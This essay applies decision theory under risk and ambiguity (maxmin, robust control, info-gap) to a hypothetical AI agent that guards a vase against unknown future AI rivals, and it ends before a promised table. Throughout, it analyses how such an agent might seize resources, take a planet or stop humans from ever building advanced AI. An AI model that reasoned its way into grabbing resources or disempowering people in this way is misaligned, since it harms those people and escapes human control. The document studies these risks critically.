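# Worst-case and ambiguity-averse reasoning about unknown future AI rivals

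## Limited goals and rivals that have not been built

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses its actions to bring about some goal. AI safety researchers have often argued that a very capable agent would gather resources, because energy, matter and computing power help with almost any task. This is easier to believe of an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible than of one with a small goal. But an agent with a small goal might still gather resources to protect that goal from other AI systems, including systems that nobody has built yet and whose abilities it cannot predict. It could assign probabilities to those systems and act on them, or it could decide that it has no probabilities worth trusting and plan for the worst system it cannot rule out. Planning for the worst might lead it to gather more resources or, less obviously, fewer. Economists and decision theorists have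 worked out rules for both approaches, mostly with insurance, investment and military budgets in mind, so their results apply to AI agents only by analogy.

An agent whose only goal is to keep one particular glass vase intact for the next thousand years has a limited goal, meaning one that some finite state of affairs would fully achieve. A second vase or a nicer shelf would be worth nothing to it. The agent might seem to have finished once it has locked the vase in a padded room.

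### Why a vase might need a fortress

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the best-known reason to think otherwise. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, make success more likely for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One of his examples is a superintelligence that cares only about what happens inside one small volume of space. It could use spare matter and energy to compute better ways of using that volume and to build "ever-more robust defenses" around it. Gathering these resources would take little effort, because a single self-reproducing probe, once launched, could gradually harvest a large part of the observable universe if it were uninhabited. If resources kept getting easier to acquire, Bostrom thought, the agent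 might go on adding safeguards indefinitely, even though each one helped much less than the last.

Thieves and earthquakes are ordinary threats to a vase, but other agents are a more open-ended worry for the AI guarding it. Next year a company may train a stronger system whose aims have nothing to do with the vase. Even without malice, that system could take the building or the land under it, or remove the guardian to get it out of the way. A defence that holds against everything in existence today may be worthless against something with better methods, so the guardian has a reason to act while it is still the stronger party. It could put its resources into thicker walls, or into making sure that nobody builds the stronger system at all.

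Bostrom's example assumes a superintelligence with no significant rivals, so it does not fully apply here. He warned that strategic considerations, which nobody yet fully understands, complicate matters for an agent unsure whether other superintelligences exist. An agent that starts late may also find that competitors already hold everything worth taking. His reasoning about easily acquired resources therefore still applies to the vase agent, but his conclusion that the gathering would continue does not.

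Researchers disagree about whether AI agents would seek resources at all. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates claims that Bostrom's wording combines. He argues that even if resources make an agent more likely to achieve a goal, it does not follow that the agent will pursue them, because agents usually have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own aims, he notes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He also finds that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems he examines establish the much stronger claim that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The theorem he examines most closely, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, shows that most ways of shuffling the rewards an agent attaches to different outcomes favour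 keeping options open. Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the values it has, and that we can infer little about its conduct by counting the values it might have had, unless training could easily have produced them.

Part of this criticism does not apply to the vase agent, which is stipulated to have one goal and no scruples to weigh against it. That makes it a clean test case but perhaps a poor model of any system trained on the whole range of human writing. Thorstad's evidence on that last point is thin, though. He asked GPT-4o, by his own account far from the best model, to imagine itself a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it declined to give people tumours for research. That answer in conversation does not show that a capable agent with resources would act decently.

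### How much, and whether it stops

An agent's security demand is the amount of resources it chooses to devote to protecting its goal from others. People who argue about this demand tend to conflate its size with whether it ever stops. A demand is satiable if it stops at a finite level even when more resources are available, and insatiable if it does not stop.

An agent's demand for resources can be insatiable even when more resources would barely help it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the vase agent faces a 10% chance of losing the vase if it does nothing, and each unit of resources halves the remaining chance. After n units, the chance of loss is 0.1/2ⁿ. If gathering more has no downside, an agent that cares only about the odds never stops, because each unit improves them a little. But after ten units the chance of loss is already below one in ten thousand, so all further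 units combined can reduce it by less than that.

If gathering each unit also involves mining or construction with a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking the vase, the agent stops at six units. The sixth removes about 0.16 percentage points of risk and adds 0.1, while the seventh adds the same amount but removes only about 0.08. The same condition applies to Bostrom's agent that must make 32 paperclips and never becomes certain enough of its count. Bostrom has it checking forever only if further checks sacrifice nothing that matters to it.

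A different threat can reverse this result. If only a planet-sized shield can stop the rival, and a larger one adds nothing, the agent takes the planet and then stops. Its demand is satiable, but anyone living there still loses the planet. The insatiable agent of the first example, meanwhile, might go on for centuries adding only a few grams of shielding a year. We therefore can't tell how much an agent would gather, or whether it would be safe to live beside, just from knowing whether it would ever stop.

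The figures in these examples (10%, a halving with each unit) are arbitrary. The whole calculation depends on them, so a real agent would need some basis for choosing them.

### Risk, ambiguity and two urns

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk, such as the chance of rolling a six on a fair die or the rate of fires among many similar houses, from uncertainty that can't be measured. Later writers call the second kind Knightian uncertainty, or ambiguity. Here it means that the agent has no single credible probability distribution.

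Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, illustrated the distinction with a pair of bets in 1961. Urn A holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn B also holds 100 red and black balls, but in an undisclosed mix. A bettor picks a colour and an urn, and wins a dollar if a ball drawn from that urn is the chosen colour. With urn A, people typically do not mind which colour they bet on. Offered a choice of urns, they prefer A whether they are betting on red or black.

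No probability fits both choices. Write p for the chance of drawing red from urn B:

- Preferring urn A for the bet on red requires 1/2 > p.
- Preferring urn A for the bet on black requires 1/2 > 1 − p, which means p > 1/2.

These choices violate expected utility, which weights the value of each outcome by a single probability and picks the act with the highest total. Changing the prize does not remove the conflict, because every bet pays either the same amount or nothing, so the value of the prize cancels out of both comparisons. Risk aversion, a dislike of spread in outcomes, cannot explain the choices for the same reason. The bettors show ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones.

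The urn preference has been observed in people, and it is somewhat fragile. The psychologists Craig Fox and Amos Tversky reported in 1995 that it appears when people compare a vague bet with a clearer one, but not when they judge the vague bet alone. Some of it may come from suspicion that whoever filled urn B wants the bettor to lose. The urns therefore don't show that an AI agent would or should choose the same way. They do show that a consistent-looking pattern of choice can exist without being based on any probability. Theorists have since built formal rules for choosing this way, such as maxmin, under which an agent judges each act by the worst probabilities it cannot rule out.

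### Why the next systems look like urn B

For the vase agent, the risk of burglary is close to a draw from urn A, because police records give a rate of break-ins and locks have a track record. There are no such records for an AI system that somebody will build in five years. Existing systems are the closest thing to a sample, but they are weaker than the future systems that matter, and even they are hard to measure.

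The evaluation organisation METR tracks new AI systems on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It measures them by their 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which METR predicts that an AI agent will succeed half the time. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The top of that range is more than six times the bottom, even though METR could test the system directly.

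Time horizons are an uneven measure of AI capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, described the capabilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure.

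The abilities of later systems depend on choices that people have yet to make, so better instruments would not settle the matter. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. They mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but in the same post they urge the industry to pause, which would make that assumption false. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown, OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. An agent that wanted to assign probabilities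 to its future rivals would therefore have to estimate how this disagreement is likely to end.

The forecasts have also moved quickly. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had shifted from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. This milestone, which comes before the superhuman researcher, is reached when a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Even their most aggressive model at that time gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November, but that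 month Lifland and colleagues concluded that it was.

They drew the 1.7 from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of the redacted material allowed several plausible readings. Other observers reached different conclusions from the same news. The commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the whole approach overstates what AI does in real work. He points to OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of tasks its systems complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the popular extrapolations imply.

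Disagreement of this sort does not prove that a credible probability is out of reach. People disagree about elections as well, and something with a 4% chance ought to happen one time in twenty-five. A stronger reason for calling future rivals ambiguous is that the forecasts cover only part of what the vase agent needs to know. For any one rival, the chance of losing the vase to it is a product:

P(somebody builds it) × P(its aims collide with the vase, if it exists) × P(it gets through the defences, if they collide)

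Dates and growth rates provide evidence about the first factor but little about the middle one, which depends on what future developers will train their systems to pursue. The last factor depends on how well defences that the agent can describe would work against methods of attack that nobody has invented. The vase agent cannot list its possible rivals, whereas Ellsberg's bettor can list every possible mix in urn B, because 100 balls in two colours allow exactly 101 mixes.

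## The case for putting probabilities on future rivals anyway

The vase agent still has to decide how much to spend on defences against rivals it cannot list. Spending nothing is the best choice only if the rivals are unlikely enough or the defences useless enough. Any amount it chooses is in effect a bet on what those rivals will be like. Defenders of expected utility think it should base that bet on an explicit probability.

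In symbols, the expected utility of an act a is a sum over the possible states of the world s, where P is the probability of a state and U is the value of the outcome:

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

The vase agent can give a value of 1 to outcomes where the vase survives and 0 to all others. The expected utility of an act is then the probability that the vase survives, and it is hard to see what else the agent should maximise. Under any other rule, it would sometimes pick an act that was, by its own best guess, less likely to save the vase than another available act.

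In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage explained how an agent can have probabilities without any frequencies to base them on. Suppose the vase agent can afford only one of two display cases. The first protects against fire, which has a known chance of 3%, and the second against an AI system that nobody has built yet. If the agent chooses the second, it acts as if the AI system had more than a 3% chance of getting to the vase. If it would be indifferent between the cases when the chance of fire was 7%, then 7% is its probability for the AI system, even if it never calculated one. Savage proved that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions always behaves as if it maximised expected utility using a single set of probabilities. Patrick Suppes built a similar theory and explained the appeal of the approach in *Role of subjective probability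 and utility in decision making*. According to Suppes, people disagreed so much about what probability was that those most concerned with the foundations would accept numbers only if they could infer them from a pattern of choices.

According to the economists Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Savage's followers conclude that an agent that doesn't know the probabilities had better adopt some, because it can't meet Savage's conditions otherwise. Gilboa and Marinacci doubt this conclusion. An agent might also reasonably ask what it would lose by breaking the conditions.

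### Trading in circles

An agent with cyclic preferences might lose resources. Suppose it owns a vault but prefers guards to a vault, a decoy to guards, and a vault to a decoy, each by enough to give up one unit of resources for the swap. After three swaps, it would own a vault again and have three fewer units of resources.

1. A trader offers guards in exchange for the vault and one unit. The agent accepts.
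2. The trader offers a decoy in exchange for the guards and one unit. The agent accepts.
3. The trader offers the vault back in exchange for the decoy and one unit. The agent accepts.

The agent now has the vault it started with and three units fewer, and the trader can begin again.

Some AI researchers generalise from trades like these to a prediction about advanced AI. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reconstructs their argument and rejects it. He starts from four conditions that together guarantee that an agent acts as if it maximised expected utility:

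- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options, if only to find them equally good.
- Transitivity: if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: it would give up a middling option for a gamble between the best and the worst, if the chance of the worst were small enough, and would refuse the gamble if that chance were large enough.
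- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come mixed with the same chance of some third option.

If an agent that violated any axiom of expected utility theory faced a guaranteed loss, and developers and competition removed AI systems that accept such losses, the remaining systems would act as expected-utility maximisers.

An agent without probabilities doesn't usually have circular preferences like those of the vault's owner. A maxmin agent ranks every act by its worst case, so its ranking is complete and transitive, but it violates independence. If it is indifferent between betting on red and on black from Ellsberg's undisclosed urn, it would rather let a coin pick the colour, because the coin makes its chance of winning exactly one half. Other rules violate completeness by leaving some pairs of acts unranked. Bales thinks existing arguments show that each of these violations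 exposes an agent to a guaranteed loss, although he notes that Elliott Thornley disputes the argument for completeness in the case of AI.

Nobody has found such an argument for continuity. This matters for security because an agent can violate continuity by paying a penny to avoid a 10% risk of disaster, another to avoid a 1% risk, another to avoid a 0.1% risk, and so on, however small the risk becomes. A vase agent that also liked money, but always put the vase first, would behave this way. Each penny reduces its risk, so it never suffers a guaranteed loss, and the threat of exploitation gives it no reason to stop buying protection.

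Bales also doubts that advanced AI would avoid every exploitable pattern. Company boards vote by majority, which can produce circular preferences, yet many companies do well in fierce competition. To exploit an AI system, someone would have to know its preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right goods to trade. A stronger rival could more easily use force or false information, which work just as well on an agent with perfectly consistent preferences. Meeting the conditions also takes computing effort that a developer could use for other abilities. Bales concludes that fear of exploitation may push AI systems closer to expected utility, especially where exploitation is likely, but not make them conform to it fully.

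Even an AI system that maximised expected utility would be hard to predict without knowing something about its goals. As Bales points out with a similar example about fruit, the trader's victim could be a maximiser if it valued a decoy on Tuesday and a vault on Wednesday. This is less of a problem for the vase agent, whose goal is fixed by assumption, than for systems that companies train. For the vase agent, the better argument is still that it wants the vase to survive and so should do what makes survival most likely.

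### When another unit is worth buying

How much protection would the agent buy if it had probabilities? Let p(x) be the chance that the vase survives when the agent devotes x units of resources to protecting it. Let V be the value of the vase's survival and c the value of one unit in other uses. The agent chooses x to maximise

p(x)V − cx

If each unit helps less than the last, it should keep buying until

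p′(x)V = c

The left side is the gain in survival probability from a little more protection, multiplied by the value of survival. The right side is the value those resources would have elsewhere.

In the earlier example, each unit put into protection halves an initial 10% chance of loss. If survival is worth 1,000 units, the agent again stops at six, because the seventh would be worth only 0.8 of a unit. If survival were worth a million units, the agent would stop at 16. Making survival a thousand times more valuable adds only ten units to the agent's demand because protection reduces the risk so quickly.

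This changes a great deal if extra protection reduces the risk more slowly. Suppose the chance of loss after n units is 0.1/(n + 1), so the first unit still halves the risk but later ones do much less. The agent then buys 9 units if survival is worth 1,000, and 315 if it is worth a million. In both cases the agent eventually stops buying, but how much it buys depends heavily on how fast extra protection loses its effect, which is one of the things the agent knows least about.

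### When resources have no other use

In these examples the agent stops because it has something better to do with its resources, so c is above zero. The original vase agent has nothing better to do with them, so its c is zero. Like the agent in the first example that never stopped, it keeps buying as long as another unit raises the chance of survival at all, whatever the value of V.

A limited goal does not guarantee that an agent will stop building defenses, and may even remove a reason to stop. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has to weigh every wall against the clips it could make from the same steel. It would still take everything in reach, but it might use less of it for walls.

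Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, AI researchers who expect superintelligence to end in human extinction, reach a similar conclusion in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They observe that a person stops wanting more oxygen once there is enough but may never stop wanting a better world, and that one insatiable preference makes the whole set insatiable. They expect an AI to have many messy goals, at least one of which would probably be hard to satisfy.

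Two of their examples concern security. An AI that was never certain it had achieved its goal would use the universe's resources to raise its confidence by tiny amounts. An AI that wanted to defend something until the end of time would build defences against aliens who might arrive millions of years later. They suggest that even an AI that cared only about painting one particular car red could probably find ways to use more energy checking the colour and making sure nobody ever painted the car blue.

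The argument works only if c is close to zero. That condition fits the car painter better than the AI with many messy goals, which has other uses for every unit of resources. The AI with messy goals would stop adding to its defences once those other uses were worth more, although it might never stop seeking more resources overall. People in the way of either one would lose everything, but only the car painter would take it all for security.

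Extra resources must also keep improving the odds, if only slightly. Yudkowsky and Soares have good reason to say that an AI might never be certain, because an agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability can't reach complete certainty while any alternative it takes seriously still fits the evidence. But extra resources may not reduce the remaining doubt. If the only remaining danger is a weapon that goes through walls, another wall won't help. A real computer also rounds its numbers, so at some point it would register no improvement.

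Finally, the argument requires that gathering resources not endanger the goal, and even a risk far smaller than the earlier one in a thousand makes the agent stop. If each unit gathered brings a one-in-a-trillion chance of breaking the vase, the agent stops at 36 units when each unit of protection halves the risk, and at about 316,000 when protection follows the slower pattern. A real agent would often face much greater danger. Machines sent to collect material could malfunction and become rivals themselves, and an AI system caught taking over a power station today would probably be switched off. The argument is therefore most convincing for an agent that nobody can stop any more.

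Yudkowsky and Soares mention another threat that does not depend on endless accumulation: humans could build a rival superintelligence. Suppose the agent saw a 5% chance in each century that people would build a rival able to take the vase. Over a thousand years, the chance of losing the vase this way would be about 40%. Almost any expected-utility maximiser that valued the vase would devote a lot of resources to removing that risk, even if it had other good uses for them. It might make sure that people could never build advanced AI, and then stop. Like the demand for a planet-sized shield, this demand could be fully met, but meeting it would still be very bad for people.

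### Rivals that are almost certainly not coming

Most rivals the agent can imagine are far less likely than that. One might arrive from another galaxy, or use undiscovered physics, and overwhelm any ordinary defence. If there is no limit to how much the agent can lose, such rivals can dominate the calculation. A one-in-a-trillion chance of losing something worth a quadrillion units counts for as much as the certain loss of a thousand.

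Pascal's wager works the same way. In Gilboa and Marinacci's reconstruction, salvation is infinitely better than the alternatives, so a pious life has the higher expected value as long as the probability that God exists is above zero.

The vase agent has some protection against this reasoning because its utility is bounded: no rival can do anything worse to it than destroy the vase. If the vase's survival is worth 1,000 units, removing a one-in-a-trillion threat is worth at most a billionth of a unit, and the agent can sensibly ignore it. But it can't ignore all such threats together, because a billion separate threats of that size add up to a risk of about 0.1%, and a defence that worked against all of them would be worth about one unit.

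The bound also makes no difference when resources have no other use. The decision depends on how much survival is worth compared with a unit of resources, and if the unit is worth nothing, any gain in safety is worth having. The agent is then back in Pascal's position, where it doesn't need to estimate how likely the galactic invader is, as long as the chance is above zero and more resources would help.

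A bound on utility causes a further difficulty for agents with more varied goals. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory for valuing uncertain prospects has one of three unwelcome features. A reckless theory requires an agent to give up any sure thing for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain. A timid theory allows an agent to pass up an arbitrarily large potential gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. The remaining theories violate transitivity.

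An agent with bounded utility avoids recklessness by being timid. If its utility can't go above 1 and is already 0.999, no gain, however large, can justify more than a 0.1% chance of losing everything. Such an agent won't pursue tiny chances of vast wealth, but it has a strong reason to spend vast sums on removing even small risks to what it has.

### Is the number arbitrary?

The agent does need to know how likely its rivals are once its resources have other uses, or if it has to divide them between, say, thicker walls and preventing the rival. According to Gilboa and Marinacci, Savage's conditions may persuade an agent to have a probability but don't help it decide which one. They describe John, a 70-year-old smoker who looks up his risk of heart disease on five websites and gets answers from 25% to 53%. They question whether it would be rational for him to pick one figure arbitrarily and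 base an important decision on it. He might do better to admit that he doesn't know, which an expected-utility maximiser can't do. Gilboa (2014), in *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, also rejects the view that rationality requires quantifying all uncertainty with probabilities.

The amount of protection the vase agent buys depends heavily on the probability of loss it starts with. Suppose survival is again worth 1,000 units and each unit of protection halves the risk. The agent buys three units of protection if it starts from a 1% chance of loss, six from 10%, and eight from 50%. With the slower protection, it buys 2, 9 and 21 units for the same starting chances.

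Bayesians reply that the agent can express its ignorance by spreading its belief over all these figures. If it gives each a probability of one third, its overall chance of loss is about 20%, and with the faster protection it buys seven units. Because its belief is spread out, it will change its mind quickly when evidence comes in and will spend resources to gather more. Soares made this case in *Knightian uncertainty*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He accepts that people should widen their error bars, expect surprises and often put off decisions until they know more, but he thinks they can do all this while maximising expected utility.

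This is a good answer when the agent has time to learn. It is less satisfying for a single, final purchase, because an agent that had measured the risk at exactly 20% would buy the same seven units. Critics think ignorance should make some difference here. A Bayesian can reply that it shouldn't, because both agents spend the same amount and have the same chance of keeping the vase.

A wide prior can also contain hidden assumptions. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival appears, its strength could be anywhere from 1 to 10 billion units, a defence holds only if it is at least as strong as the rival, and survival is worth a million units. If the agent regards each tenfold range of strength as equally likely, it buys about 4,300 units of defence. If it regards each individual strength as equally likely, nearly all the possible rivals are enormous, so one more unit of defence adds almost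 nothing to its chance of survival, and it buys none. Both are natural ways to describe knowing nothing about the rival's strength. The agent has to choose between them without evidence, so the objection about arbitrariness still applies to a wider prior.

The philosopher Adam Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, defends precise probabilities by asking what an agent would do without them. Suppose a bookmaker announces two bets, to be offered one straight after the other:

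- Bet A loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains tomorrow and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Anyone who takes both bets is certain to gain $5. An agent with a single probability of rain takes at least one of them, because A is a good bet below 60% and B is a good bet above 40%. But suppose an agent says only that the chance of rain is between 10% and 80%. Bet A loses $5 on average if the chance is 80%, and bet B loses $7.50 on average if it is 10%. An agent that judges each bet by its worst case turns down both and misses a sure $5. Elga thinks no perfectly rational agent could do this. The agent could avoid the mistake by always betting as if the chance were 45%, the midpoint of its range, but then it would be acting on a precise probability, which it claimed not to have.

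The example is less damaging to a maxmin agent that thinks ahead. Once it holds bet A, adding bet B turns a worst case of losing $5 on average into a certain gain of $5. It knows it would then take B, so it takes A. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Elga's paper, *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a commenter makes the related point that someone who knows both bets are coming can see that taking both beats taking neither, whatever the probability of rain. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, likewise argue that Elga assumes too much and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable choices over time.

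Thinking ahead does not solve every problem with ambiguity aversion. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's pattern of choice as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as avoiding information or being swayed by sunk costs. The vase agent might refuse a free look at a rival's design. Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two out of Three Ain't Bad*, replies that this seemingly unreasonable behaviour comes from basic trade-offs that agents face under ambiguity.

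In *Knightian uncertainty*, Soares raises a different objection, that maxmin is cautious only about uncertainty without known odds. In his example, an agent doesn't know which of two boxes it faces and has to open one of two drawers. One drawer pays $2 or $10, depending on the box. The other is a gamble with known odds that loses $1,000 99% of the time, but a rare large prize makes its average payoff in the worse box slightly higher than the first drawer's. The maxmin agent assumes it has the worse box, so it takes the gamble. Soares thinks caution belongs in the utilities, so that an agent that dreads losing $1,000 gives that outcome a very low value. This advice is of little use to the vase agent, which has only two outcomes to value and already wants the better one as much as it can.

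An agent that refuses to choose a single probability still faces the problem of arbitrariness, because it has to choose its admitted set, the probability models it doesn't rule out. If it considers every chance of rain from 10% to 80%, it needs a reason for leaving out 5% and 90%. Evidence might supply one for the weather. For AI systems that nobody has built, the limits of the set may be as hard to justify as a single number, and a maxmin agent bases its defences on those limits.

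## The case that planning for the worst demands more security

An agent that refuses to settle on one probability still has to decide how much security it needs. Three rules made for this situation, maxmin, the entropy-penalised rule and info-gap robustness, seem to favour more security. Under each, the agent acts as if the threat were worse than its best estimate. A worse threat calls for more defence, so the agent should want more protection than an expected-utility maximiser with the same best estimate.

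That last step assumes that each unit of protection removes the same share of the risk, however large the risk is. This holds in the vase examples so far, so a unit is worth five times as much against a 50% threat as against a 10% one. If defences worked differently, an agent could take a threat more seriously without having any reason to spend more on protection.

### The worst probability in the set

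The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave maxmin its modern form in 1989. The agent has an admitted set of probability models, M, and gives each act a the value

V(a) = min over P in M of Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

An agent following the maxmin rule calculates each act's expected utility under every model in the set, then chooses the act whose lowest expected utility is highest.

The vase agent from the earlier example can't tell whether its chance of loss is 1%, 10% or 50%, and survival is worth 1,000 units. Under maxmin it plans for 50%, which is the worst case at any level of protection. If each unit of protection halves the risk, it buys eight units, only one more than if it thought the three figures equally likely. With the slower protection, whose later units help much less, it buys 21 instead of 13. So even extreme pessimism adds little protection when protection works quickly,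 and a good deal more when it works slowly.

Abraham Wald's older version of the rule, from 1945, ignores probabilities and ranks options only by their worst outcomes. *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (Sniedovich, 2007) illustrates it with a choice of one sealed envelope from several. One contains either 201 or 202 Australian dollars. Another contains one of six amounts, ranging from 2 dollars to 500 million. Wald's rule selects the first because it guarantees at least 201 dollars. Sniedovich, a mathematician who defends the use of maxmin, still warns that it can sacrifice a great deal by over-protecting against uncertainty.

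### An opponent who has to pay

Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, take a gentler rule from robust control, a branch of engineering concerned with systems that keep working when the engineer's model is wrong. The agent starts from its best estimate, P₀. It then imagines an opponent who can swap that estimate for a worse one, but who pays more the further the replacement strays:

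W(a) = min over P of [ Σ P(s) × U(a, s) + θ × Σ P(s) × log(P(s)/P₀(s)) ]

The second sum is the relative entropy of P with respect to P₀, which is zero when the two match and grows as they diverge. The number θ determines how large a penalty the opponent faces for that divergence. When θ is very large, the opponent changes almost nothing, so the agent behaves almost like an expected-utility maximiser. When θ is very small, the penalty is negligible, and the agent plans for the worst outcome it considers possible at all.

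The opponent's best choice has a simple form:

P*(s) ∝ P₀(s) × exp(−U(a, s)/θ)

Probability shifts from good outcomes to bad ones, and more of it shifts when θ is small. The table shows the effect on a vase agent whose best estimate is a 10% chance of loss, when each unit of protection halves the risk. θ is measured in the same units as the vase's value.

| θ | Chance of loss the agent plans for, before any protection | Units of protection it buys |
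|---|---|---|
| Infinite (expected utility) | 10% | 6 |
| 10,000 | 11% | 6 |
| 1,000 | 23% | 7 |
| 200 | 94% | 11 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 17 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 144 |
| 1 | almost 100% | 0 |

The table supports the case for more security down to θ = 10. Each unit of resources spent on protection halves the risk, which raises the opponent's penalty for making the loss certain by about 0.69 × θ. At θ = 10 the increase is 6.9 units of value, so the agent keeps adding protection until the penalty roughly equals the vase's value. At θ = 1 the increase is only 0.69, less than the unit of resources it uses, so the agent adds no protection. More fear of being wrong therefore leads to more protection only up to a point, and in this example protection falls abruptly from 144 units to none.

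In a related result from insurance theory, Aygün, Laeven and Stadje (2023), in *Higher-Order Ambiguity Attitudes*, show that an "ambiguity prudent" agent buys more insurance when the size of a possible loss is ambiguous than when it is known. Roughly, such an agent especially wants improvements in the worst state, even if a middling state gets worse. Any agent that follows Hansen and Sargent's rule is ambiguity prudent. The reasoning resembles that behind precautionary saving, in which people save because they are unsure of their future income.

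By analogy, an AI agent with many things to protect might want more security if it didn't know how many of them a rival would destroy. The result doesn't apply to the vase agent, which knows exactly how much it could lose. That agent also can't buy ordinary insurance, because no payment would bring back the vase.

### How wrong the estimate can be

Info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, starts from a minimum acceptable result. The agent has a best estimate and a set F(α) of models that differ from it by no more than α. The sets are nested, so F(α) grows as α does. An act's robustness is the largest error it can survive:

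α̂(a) = the largest α for which EU(a) ≥ R under every model in F(α)

Here R is the minimum. The agent picks the act with the greatest robustness, even if another act has a higher expected utility under the best estimate.

Suppose the vase agent has the slower protection and a best estimate of 10%. Expected utility again recommends nine units, which reduces the risk to 1%. The agent's expected value is then 981 units, which is the vase's value of 1,000 minus nine spent on protection and an expected loss of ten. If the agent would accept 961, nine units are enough even if the true risk is three times its estimate. Buying 19 units lets it underestimate the risk by a factor of four, the largest error it can allow for at that level. If it would accept 901, it buys 49 units and can underestimate the risk by a factor of 25.

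The agent with lower standards spends more on security because it treats the gap between the best result and its minimum as slack, and uses much of that slack to protect itself from its own mistakes. An agent that insisted on the best result, 981, would have no slack. It would therefore buy nine units, as the expected-utility maximiser does, and any error for the worse would take it below its minimum.

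Planning for the worst can't make an agent with no other use for its resources demand more security, because the agent already takes every unit that helps. The case for greater demand therefore applies to agents that give up something when they build defences. In every example here, these agents demand at least as much security when they plan for the worst as they do under expected utility, except at θ = 1, where their demand drops to zero. They still reach a point where they want no more.

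### A defence budget with unreliable estimates

The examples above use invented numbers and a single kind of defence. Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled (2019), in *Allocating Security Expenditures under Knightian Uncertainty*, work through a richer case, although it concerns a country rather than an AI agent. The country may come under attack during the next decade. Its government can buy two kinds of forces:

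- Precision forces rely on accurate weapons, satellites and information technology, which let small mobile units do the work of large ones.
- Traditional forces are large formations of troops with tanks, artillery, ships and bombers.

Whatever the government does not spend on defence, its citizens can consume. If x₁ and x₂ are the shares of national resources that go to precision and traditional forces, consumption without an attack is C = 1 − x₁ − x₂. An attack destroys a fraction D of it. With q for the chance of attack and u for the value of consumption, expected utility is

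q × E[u((1 − D)C)] + (1 − q) × u(C)

Ben-Gad and colleagues assume that adding either precision or traditional forces lowers the estimated chance of attack and generally lowers the average damage. They also assume that, for a fixed budget, precision forces keep losses lower in most attacks but sometimes fail completely, and that moving money to traditional forces makes extreme damage, defined as 60% of output, less likely.

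In their example, a country that spends 10% of its resources on defence, split evenly, has an estimated 40.4% chance of attack, and an attack would cost it the equivalent of 35.7% of a year's consumption. If it spends 40%, the chance is still 19.3% and the cost 26.4%.

The government doesn't trust these estimates, and allows that the chance of attack and the probability of each level of damage could be wrong by a fraction α. To find the worst case for a given α, Ben-Gad and colleagues raise the chance of attack by that fraction, capping it at 100%, and move probability from damage below the median to damage above it. At α = 1, only the worse half of the damage distribution is left. As α rises above 1, they keep a smaller and smaller share of the worst outcomes.

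They then ask how the government should spend if it will tolerate a given loss of consumption compared with the best expected result. The table gives their results, with the two kinds of spending added together.

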